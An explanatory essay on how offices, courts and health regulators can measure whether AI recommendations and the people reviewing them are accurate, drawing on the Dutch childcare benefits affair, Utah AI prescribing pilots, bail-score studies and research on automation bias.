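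### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and later checked whether they were entitled to it. It read the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid a small part of the cost herself might have to return the whole year's allowance. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and its compensation scheme covers benefits from 2005 to 2019.

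From 2013 the authority also scored applications for risk with a statistical model that learned from past cases and used Dutch nationality as one factor. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found that they were not told why a score was high. The model helped to choose whom staff would investigate, but the ruinous debts came from the repayment rule and from officials who treated small mistakes as fraud. A better algorithm would therefore not have prevented the affair.

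In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman published a report on the same group, more than 200 families, and also recommended compensation, but he could not order it.

Parents who appealed got little help from the courts. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the authority's strict reading of the law, and the many failed appeals were part of what went wrong. The court changed its position in October 2019. By then, journalists and two persistent members of parliament had begun to force the government to release documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

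### Who could get the evidence

In each country, somebody outside the organisation gave a public or formal warning years before the practice gave way.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 1999 | 2015 | 2005 |
| People affected | Hundreds convicted, 9,100 compensated by the Post Office's count | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents |
| Outside warning | Press report, May 2009 | Tribunal ruling, March 2017 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 |
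| Turning point | High Court judgment, December 2019 | Government's concession in court, November 2019 | Council of State ruling, October 2019 |
| Time from warning to turning point | More than 10 years | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months |

The bodies that gave these warnings lacked either evidence or power. Computer Weekly could publish complaints but could not demand Fujitsu's records. The two ombudsmen could ask for documents and recommend a remedy, but not impose one. Carney's tribunal had enough evidence to reach the right answer, but its ruling bound the agency only in the case it decided.

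Bodies that could compel disclosure uncovered much more. The High Court action brought out Fujitsu's log of known errors, which no individual defendant had been able to use. Australia's royal commission questioned ministers and officials about the 2014 legal advice, and the Dutch committee questioned its witnesses under oath. But both inquiries began only after the harmful practice had ended. Such inquiries are also slow. The Horizon inquiry began in 2020. It held 226 days of hearings and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. In July 2026 its chair was still giving updates on the rest of the report, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026). *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, on the website Post Office Scandal, reports that the police are waiting for the final report before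 they recommend charges.

The kind of fault may explain some of the difference in speed. Anyone could find the fault in Robodebt by checking its calculations against the law, and one concession in court undermined every debt based on averaging. The Dutch dispute was also mainly about what the law meant. But the sub-postmasters had to show that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and their opponents owned the records that could show this.

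A fault in the benefits office's AI would probably be more like Horizon's. It might misread some bonuses and not others, with no written rule for a court to strike down. The office and its supplier would hold most of the evidence.

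## What an unchallenged record shows, and how to test it

The benefits office already has some evidence about its AI, because its log records every recommendation that a caseworker rejected. Suppose caseworkers rejected 1% of last year's 100,000 recommendations, and all 1,000 rejections were right, so f = 0. The override rate, qd + (1 − q)f, then reduces to qd, and the office knows that

qd = 1%

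Many combinations of AI error rate and caseworker detection rate would produce the same log. If the AI is wrong on 1% of 100,000 claims and the caseworkers catch every error, no wrong recommendation gets through. If it is wrong on 10% and they catch one error in ten, 9,000 wrong recommendations get through. In both cases, the log contains 99,000 confirmations and 1,000 rejections.

| Error rate (q) | Detection rate (d) | False override rate (f) | Override rate | Wrong recommendations confirmed |
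|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 0% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 9,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9,900 |

In the last row, the caseworkers reject one claim in a hundred at random, so they also overturn 900 correct recommendations.

Ten more years of records at the same rate wouldn't help the office choose between the rows, because every row predicts about 1,000 rejections a year. A change in the rate is ambiguous too. If it falls from 3% to 1%, the developers may have removed two-thirds of the errors, or the caseworkers may have stopped looking for them. Appeals can't settle the matter either, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those the office refused.

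Years of agreement don't by themselves show that a system deserves trust. They become useful evidence once the office knows how often its caseworkers catch the AI's errors. If caseworkers catch at least half, and are right whenever they override the AI, a 1% override rate means that the AI is wrong on at most 2% of claims. Raees and Papangelis applied a similar standard in their research review, excluding experiments that measured only how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer.

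### Results that nobody sees

An office often sees the results of only some of its decisions, which makes it hard to discover later which ones were wrong. Suppose an AI picks 5,000 of 100,000 claims for closer review, and staff find mistakes in 1,000 of them. That 20% success rate doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed, because nobody has checked the other 95,000 claims. The AI has found about half of all the mistakes if 1% of those claims contain one, but fewer than one in ten if 10% do.

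Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to check the prediction behind it. When a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. The court's records can show that some people with low scores went on to offend, but not how many of those jailed for high scores would not have offended. A correct VioGén warning can even look like a mistake. If the police respond to a high score by protecting a woman and her former partner stays away, the statistics show a high score and no violence.

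The benefits office has this problem with refusals. It stays in contact with the people it pays, so it may learn from a later payslip that it overpaid someone. But it loses contact with people it refuses, such as the woman whose bonus the AI misread, and nobody learns how she would have fared with the money.

Doctronic's prescription renewal program in Utah avoids part of the problem, because a physician sees the requests the AI won't renew as well as those it will. The agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the AI in each group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests in the first five months and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it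 passed on, which a review of the renewals alone would not have shown.

### When old decisions become the answer key

The benefits office might test a new version of the AI by comparing its answers with the final decisions in last year's files. Some of those decisions could be wrong, even though a caseworker approved every one. If the old AI was wrong on 10% of claims and caseworkers caught a tenth of the errors, as in the third row of the table, the files contain 91,000 right decisions and 9,000 wrong ones.

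The old AI matches the files on 99% of claims because caseworkers overruled it only 1,000 times. A perfect new AI would match them on only 91%, because it would disagree with the 9,000 mistakes still in the files. An office that chose the AI with the higher match rate would therefore keep the worse one.

A common measure of an AI's success is its agreement with the staff. Nevada's contract for its appeals tool uses this measure, and Doctronic's proposal to Utah compares the AI with "physician decision-making patterns". The measure works well only if the staff reach their answers independently, rather than mostly accepting the AI's.

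The same mistakes can also enter the software. Mitchell and colleagues warned about developers who train an AI on its users' approvals, and a tool that selects claims for review has a similar weakness. If its developers retrain it on the mistakes that staff found, it will get better at picking similar claims, but the training data will include no mistakes from the kinds of claim it has always passed over.

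Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judge it too cautious. That could get more patients their medicine sooner, but if some of those physicians were too lenient, the company would build their leniency into the AI. The company's proposal also promises to use clinical outcomes in training, which would be a better guide as long as the company hears about bad outcomes.

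### Deciding a case again without seeing the answer

The most direct way to measure the error rate is to decide some claims twice. The office draws 500 claims at random from all those the AI handled last year, including those that caseworkers confirmed in seconds. It removes the AI's recommendation, any summary the AI wrote and the first caseworker's decision, then gives each file to an experienced caseworker to decide from scratch. If her answer differs from the AI's, a third person works out which is right, without knowing which came from the AI.

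Deciding the 500 claims again blind takes 250 hours at 30 minutes a claim, plus the time spent on disagreements. If the AI was wrong on 20 of them, the estimate of q is 4%, and the true figure probably lies between 2.5% and 6%. The log shows how many of those 20 errors the first caseworker caught, but 20 is too few to estimate d precisely.

The third person matters a lot when the AI is accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of claims and the experienced caseworker is wrong on 5%. They will disagree on about 6% of claims, mostly because of her mistakes. An office that treated her answers as the truth would put the AI's error rate at about 6%, six times the real rate.

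In some fields, careful experts often disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a tool called AI Consult, physicians rated other clinicians' work. Their agreement on whether a case contained an error scored 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They judged treatment errors to be 12.7% less common with the tool. Ratings by two OpenAI models for the same study showed reductions of about 19% and 21.5%.

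All the raters found that the tool reduced errors, so unreliable raters can still help compare two large groups of cases. They are much less useful for estimating how common errors are. A benefits claim usually has a clearer right answer than a medical consultation, but an office should still measure how often its own experts agree before it relies on their judgments.

A second decision also can't recover information that was never in the file. If another officer had assessed Lobna Hemid's risk from the same 35 answers, he might well have rated it low again, because nobody had asked her neighbours what they had heard.

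### A second look at only some of the cases

The sample has to be random, and Utah's renewals pilot shows how much this can matter. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and asked for more information about the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed that 9%, which raised the share of all recommended renewals that at least one physician thought appropriate to 97%.

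The second figure, 97%, could only be higher than the first, 91%. The Utah Department of Commerce describes further review for cases where the AI and the physician disagree, so a wrong renewal that the first physician approved would not get a second look. Second physicians changed the result in the AI's favour in 6% of cases. If they had also reviewed the approvals, and were exactly as strict as the first physicians, one would expect them to change about 6% against the AI, leaving about 85% approved by both. The same AI could score 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from either physician, the first one or both.

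None of these is an accuracy rate, because a physician who asks for a new blood test may not think the AI was wrong. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. But a 9% disagreement rate is good evidence that the physicians weren't approving everything automatically. It is still unknown how many of the 91% they approved were bad renewals.

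### Planting errors in the queue

Yin and colleagues proposed paying reviewers for catching planted errors, wrong recommendations that an employer deliberately mixes into the queue. The employer can also use these errors to measure the reviewers' detection rate, which can't be determined from the log alone.

Suppose the office plants 200 errors and caseworkers catch 50, so d is 25%. The log shows that they also rejected 1,500 genuine recommendations during the year. A senior colleague re-examines these and finds that 1,000 rejections were right and 500 were wrong. Correct overrides are therefore 1% of the 100,000 claims, and

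q = correct overrides ÷ d = 1% ÷ 25% = 4%

The AI was wrong on about 4,000 claims. Caseworkers caught 1,000 of those errors and missed about 3,000. Because the office planted only 200 errors, the real detection rate could easily be anywhere from 19% to 31%, so caseworkers may have missed between about 2,200 and 4,300. Even if the lower figure is right, the office could not have learned from the log alone that so many errors got through.

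If each case takes 30 minutes, establishing the right answers for 200 planted cases takes 100 hours, and re-examining 1,500 rejections takes 750 hours. The office could reduce the 750 hours by re-examining only a random sample of the rejections.

Utah could use the same method on its renewals. If the second physicians were right, about 3% of the recommended renewals needed more information and the first physician noticed. If first physicians notice every such case, the AI's error rate is 3%. If they notice only half, it is 6%, and another 3% of renewals went out when they shouldn't have. A few dozen planted renewals would give the state a rough estimate of how many such cases first physicians notice.

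### What airports learned from fake weapons

Airports have planted errors for more than twenty years, in a practice called threat image projection. While a screener watches X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to one of the X-rays. The screener presses a button if he sees a threat, and then gets a message that the item was fictional. He also gets a message if he misses it. The airport records the share of these images that each screener catches.

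*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) strongly recommends pooling results until there are enough to score a screener fairly, and using a large library of images that represent the items screeners are supposed to find. An airport also has to allow for difficulty, since a knife is harder to spot when it is edge-on, under other objects or in a cluttered bag.

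Later data from a European airport suggest that a screener's score becomes reasonably reliable only after about 100 planted images. The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that testers tried to carry through the checkpoint, so the planted images were measuring something that mattered outside the exercise.

Scoring individual caseworkers this way would take a benefits office a long time. If 2% of recommendations were planted, a caseworker who decides 2,500 claims a year would see 50 planted ones a year and need two years to reach 100. The office could get a combined figure for all its caseworkers in only a few weeks.

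The test fails if the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. In airport screening, raters saw visible flaws in about a quarter of a sample of planted images, so a screener may learn to recognise the fakes. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of the planted errors because these look odd, but only 25% of the AI's own errors. The office would calculate that q is 1.25% and that 250 errors got through, when 3,000 actually did.

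Planting errors also makes them more common, and people are more likely to notice errors when they are common, so the detection rate may drop once the planting stops. The office can also plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. If nobody knows that the AI misreads one-off bonuses, the office won't plant that mistake.

The office can help address that last weakness by submitting fictional claims with known right answers and letting the AI make its own mistakes, much as airport testers carry real objects in real bags. Outside testers have tried to make Doctronic's AI misbehave, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says they found potential vulnerabilities to hostile users. The state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Deliberate attacks are good for finding faults, but they can't show how often ordinary patients run into them.

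### Comparing decisions with what happened later

Blind re-decision and planted errors both rely on the case file, so they can miss mistakes in it. In an audit against later outcomes, the office draws 500 decisions at random, including both refusals and grants, and compares them with evidence it didn't have at the time. For instance, it could check employers' wage records and speak to the claimants six months later. The audit estimates the share of final decisions that were wrong, whether the error came from the AI, the caseworker or a badly completed form. America's official payment error rate for SNAP comes from a related method, in which reviewers re-examine a sample of cases.

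Such audits are slow and fairly expensive. If each case takes three hours to investigate, 500 cases take 1,500 hours. By the time the results arrive, the office may be using a different version of the AI. Some refused claimants will have moved or won't want to talk to the office again. If the people hurt most by a refusal are the hardest to find, the audit will make the system look better than it is.

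A bad outcome doesn't always mean a bad decision. A cream can cause a rash even when a physician chose it properly, and a low-risk defendant can still commit a crime. To test a risk score, an auditor should compare predicted and actual rates across many cases. Among people given a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% should reoffend.

Random sampling alone can't reveal results that the decision hides, so somebody has to decide a few cases differently. This is easy for an agency whose AI selects claims for review, since opening a few hundred unselected claims at random only takes some staff time. A court could release a small random group of defendants whom it would normally jail, but other people would bear the risk. The Spanish police couldn't decently withhold protection from women with high scores to find out whether the scores were right. For a system like VioGén, some uncertainty will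 probably remain however much effort the auditors make.

### Keeping some cases away from the AI

The tests so far measure the AI and its reviewers. The office might also want to know whether claimants are better off with the AI than without it. To find out, it can randomly assign 2% of claims, or 2,000 a year, to caseworkers who decide them without seeing an AI recommendation. A panel then checks samples of these claims and the AI-assisted ones, without knowing which is which.

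Deciding a claim by hand takes 30 minutes instead of six, which adds about 800 hours of work a year, not counting the panel's time. The manual work also keeps some of the office's staff in practice and its manual procedures up to date.

Small differences are hard to detect this way. To tell an error rate of 4% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence, the panel would have to check about 6,700 claims in each group, compared with about 550 to tell 4% from 8%. A modest test can therefore show that an AI has made the error rate much higher or much lower, but finding "no significant difference" in a few hundred claims is only weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed.

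The comparison can make the AI look better than it is if the people working without it are out of practice. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas on days without AI than they had before they started using it, so comparing days with and without AI would have counted their decline as a benefit of the software. Caseworkers who know they are in the comparison group may also take unusual care, which would make the AI look worse.

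Above all, the office must choose the claims at random. Doctronic's AI passes complicated requests, and those where the patient needs new tests, to physicians. Comparing the physicians' results on those requests with the AI's results on the simple ones would make almost any AI look good.

### What a run of 500 clean cases can rule out

Suppose a panel re-decides 500 claims and finds no errors by the AI at all. The error rate may still be above zero. If the AI is wrong on a share q of claims, and each claim is independent of the others, the chance of a clean run of n claims is

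(1 − q)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out a value of q if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. For small q, the chance of a clean run is close to e^(−nq), which equals 5% when nq is about 3. By this standard, a clean run rules out error rates above about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 100,000 claims at that rate |
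|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

If the office checks 500 claims and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that the AI is wrong on no more than 0.6% of claims. That is a strong result for 250 hours of work, but an error rate of 0.6% would still mean 600 wrong recommendations a year.

The rule works only if somebody would have noticed an error. If caseworkers catch 25% of errors and report none in 500 claims, the rule puts an upper limit of 0.6% on qd, the rate of errors they would have caught. The limit on q, the overall error rate, is four times as high, at 2.4%. If caseworkers catch no errors, the rule puts no limit on q, however many claims pass without a reported error.

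A clean result applies only to the kinds of case in the sample. If 20 of the 500 claimants are self-employed, finding no errors in those 20 cases is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 14% among the self-employed. Similar claims also provide less information than the same number of varied ones. Checking 500 claims from people with the same employer and the same form of payslip is closer to repeating one test 500 times than to running 500 different tests.

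### Utah's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's AI, which Bruce reported on in October, writes first prescriptions for acne and is about to build up this sort of record. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the app can then prescribe a topical treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

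ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's description of the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has referred to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology instead mentions one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

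By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. The first 100 shouldn't really count towards the 500, because two physicians have a chance to stop anything dangerous the AI proposes in the first stage. A clean result there shows that the AI and the physicians are safe together, but most patients in the third stage will have only the AI. The evidence for them comes from patients 101 to 500, and if all 400 had no serious adverse events, the limit is about 0.75%. The first stage could supply better evidence if the company published how many dangerous prescriptions the physicians stopped.

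The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If the company ended each stage as soon as it could, a reaction that takes two months to appear would come too late to be counted in the first, and patients who joined near the end of the second would hardly have begun treatment.

The 95% target is not very demanding. Nolla Health says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If physicians agree with the AI on exactly 95 of the first 100 patients, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The two physicians work independently of each other, but both are reviewing a prescription the AI has already written. If its choice sways them, it may sway both in the same direction.

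A blind test would be unusually easy here. The state could give the face scans and questionnaires of 100 patients to dermatologists who haven't seen the AI's choices, and ask them to pick from the same list of treatments. Some disagreements with the AI would be matters of taste, so the state would also need to ask which of the AI's choices the dermatologists considered unsafe. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company give patient data, with identifying details removed, to outside auditors whom the state has vetted. Statistical validation is one of the permitted purposes, so the agreement seems to allow such a test.

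The third stage will be better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose the app treats 2,000 patients a month and makes a serious mistake with 0.5% of them, or ten patients. A 10% sample has about a 35% chance of including none of those mistakes. The extra review should catch some of the mistakes the sample misses, if patients report the side effects. This may be enough checking for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but it would be far too little for a drug where such a mistake could kill.

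### When the count has to start again

A clean run of 500 cases is evidence about the version of the software that decided them. If the developers change the AI, its error rate may change too, and the old cases no longer put a firm upper limit on that rate. A count of clean cases across three versions could come mostly from software that nobody uses any more.

After a small repair, the company can run the 500 stored cases through the new version and compare its answers with the old ones, instead of starting the test over. If 15 answers differ, a physician examines only those 15 cases, and the earlier verdicts still apply to the other 485. This should work fairly well for the acne app, whose decision depends on a scan and a questionnaire. It works less well for an AI that interviews the patient, because a new version may ask different questions and nobody knows how the patient would have answered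 them.

There are no stored cases for testing a system on new kinds of patient or claim. Before Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah, the company reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Deseret News (2026). In the renewals pilot, physicians initially agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals. Anyone who had used the first figure to predict the second would have badly overestimated it. The two figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't mean that the AI got worse.

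Both Utah companies could face this issue soon. Nolla Health and the state can amend the company's proposal, including its safety protocol, if all the parties sign. Doctronic hopes to add medicines that it initially left out for safety, including some injections. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, calls the general danger "scope creep". According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she warns that once an organisation has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original received. A state could guard against this by starting each new medicine at the first stage of review and leaving the established ones where they are.

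The error rate can also rise without any change to the software. In an earlier example, the benefits AI had an overall error rate of 0.5%, and all its mistakes fell among the 5% of claimants with irregular pay. If a local factory closed and its workers turned to casual jobs, people with irregular pay might become 20% of claimants, and the error rate would rise to 2%. The report of the test the AI passed before the factory closed would not show this increase.

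## When accepting the answer without checking is justified

Suppose the benefits office runs these tests and learns that its AI is wrong on 1% of claims, while its caseworkers, deciding alone, are wrong on 5%. It might then do better to stop reviewing most claims. If every mistake is equally serious, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when

qd > (1 − q)f

The left side is the share of claims that caseworkers correct, and the right side is the share they get wrong by overriding a correct recommendation. If q is 1% and caseworkers catch half the AI's errors, review does more harm than good once they wrongly reject more than about one correct recommendation in 200. That standard is hard to meet for people who get one claim in 20 wrong when working alone. The standard was easier for Dell'Acqua's recruiters because their AI made more errors, but they still didn't meet it.

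### Adding a person to a better system

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (by 0.23).

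The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, covered two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy it. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If an office buys an AI because it is more accurate than the staff, its reviewers would probably also do better to accept the AI's answers.

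These averages are a rough guide at best. Results varied widely between experiments, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found only 10 in which participants were told the right answers in any condition. With that feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though either figure could be due to chance. The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something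 else may account for the difference. But it fits what happened to Jones's students, who became warier of a bad assistant only when they learned the right answers. Most caseworkers get no such feedback, so the figures without feedback may apply better to them.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

The best evidence from a working public system comes from bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple tool gave each defendant points for factors such as earlier convictions and pending charges, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

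The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they had to estimate it. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Those judges' defendants show roughly how the whole group would have behaved, and the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the rest. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient.

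The share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been if the tool had been used to release defendants at the same rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence. They jailed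 more low-risk defendants and became no more accurate.

The city would know that a few of its judges were worth listening to, but it could not let only those judges override the tool because it would not know which they were. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the individual estimates are mostly too imprecise to identify them.

The judges also had less chance than the child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania to learn anything the score left out. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant questions.

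### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

An office doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. In the August 2026 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues work out which cases a person should see. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For each statement, the AI gave a probability, x, that it was true. Someone who simply follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right, the case should go to a person only when

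V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

People would have done better to follow the AI when its estimated chance was above about 69% or below about 33%. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so it was worth asking them.

The researchers tested this rule on new participants in 2024. They have since predicted how it would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by combining the new model's estimates with the behaviour of the earlier participants.

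| Who decides | GPT-4o, 2024 experiment | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A person without AI | 68.9% right | – |
| A person who sees the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise a person who sees its estimate | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With the newer model, the rule would send people about 14% of the statements, down from about 45%, and their work would add less than half a percentage point. Having a person decide every statement would subtract more than three points. People may use AI differently now than in 2024, so a new experiment could produce different figures.

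Participants went wrong mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight but gave their own information too much. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, professional radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight.

The rule works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. An AI may misread a one-off bonus with complete confidence, and the refusal would then go out without anyone checking it. An office using this rule would still have to re-decide a random sample of the confident cases.

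### What people still add to newer models

People may know things an AI doesn't and still fail to use them once they have seen its answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a plan made by an AI agent is unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without the model's help, and the model Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

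When people saw Sonnet's three best answers to each question, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A manager who watched only overall accuracy would not have noticed that the reviewers were correcting fewer of the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that seeing the answers caused the drop. They also chose tasks on which an AI scored below 70%, so the study can't show what people add to a system that is clearly better than they are.

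Combining separate answers seems to work better. In the more than 40,000 diagnoses covered by the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that mixed medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their errors tended to cancel out. But this approach needs several opinions on each case, which few offices could afford for 100,000 claims.

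People can also improve on newer models by working directly with them. In a quiz experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered just over a third correctly, and the best AI on each team about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' suggestions, so people seem to have helped mainly by choosing well between them.

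A trial in a setting closer to the benefits office involved debt cases in Los Angeles, where only 6% of the people sued respond. If nobody responds, the court can grant a default judgment, and the creditor wins without a contest. Staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 granted judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented them. They then built a language-model tool that checks the requirements and cites the relevant passages. Law students who used it were 6% more accurate than students without it, and about 26% faster. Outperforming students without the tool is an easier test than outperforming the tool alone. But where staff have only about four minutes for each check, an office might reasonably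 accept substantial help from an AI.

### When another's judgment replaces one's own

Philosophers asked when people should defer to an authority long before the question arose for AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people would do better at what they have reason to do by following its directions than by working things out themselves. He added that its directions then replace their own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied the same idea to belief. She argued that if a person is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes, the authority's belief should replace that person's own reasons for and against.

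Accepting a more accurate AI's answer without checking can be justified, even if it sounds servile. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of claims and a caseworker on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 11.6% of claims, and the AI will be right in about 84% of those disagreements. If the caseworker goes with his own view whenever he disagrees, his accuracy falls back to 90%, the same as without the AI. Thinking harder helps only if it lets him pick out the 16% of disagreements in which he is right.

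Critics of Zagzebski, such as Jennifer Lackey, reply that someone who has set aside all his own reasons can no longer tell when the authority has failed. A listener needs his own beliefs to recognise when an expert has said something outrageous.

Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones partly answers the question. He imagines adding up some thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, it is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody could tell without doing the sum again. Raz leaves open whether a clear mistake cancels an authority's claim to be followed, but he notes that people can look for clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work.

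The caseworker could defer in this way by accepting how the AI applies the income rules but looking for a few signs that it has gone wrong, such as the word "bonus" on a payslip. He would still have to open the payslip, which takes time. The office also needs evidence from a test that the AI is more accurate than he is, because without it he might be right to defer only by luck.

### What exactly is wrong with automation bias

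*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of following a wrong recommendation. In weak automation bias, a person fails to look at available evidence that contradicts the system. In strong automation bias, he looks at it and follows the system anyway. A caseworker who never opens the payslip shows weak bias, which the paper treats as negligence. If he sees the bonus on it and thinks the refusal is wrong, but confirms it because the AI is usually right, he shows strong bias. Evidence he had no reasonable chance to use doesn't count, so an official with an impossible workload isn't biased, and the blame presumably moves to whoever set the workload.

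Their main objection to strong bias is that someone who makes a serious decision about another person must be able to justify it with reasons about that person's case. The caseworker should be able to justify his refusal to the woman with reasons such as what she earned and what the rules say, and the system's general reliability is not a reason of that kind. He may still agree with the AI, as long as he has thought about the decision and made it his own. They even find an error by a deferential reviewer more troubling than the same error by a machine that someone had openly put in charge, because the reviewer was there to exercise judgment.

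They also think this deference damages the reviewer's own autonomy. He may act against what he believes, or keep trusting the system as evidence against it builds up. In time he may stop seeing himself as someone entitled to decide. They accept that a reviewer acts against his beliefs only if he is fairly sure the system is wrong.

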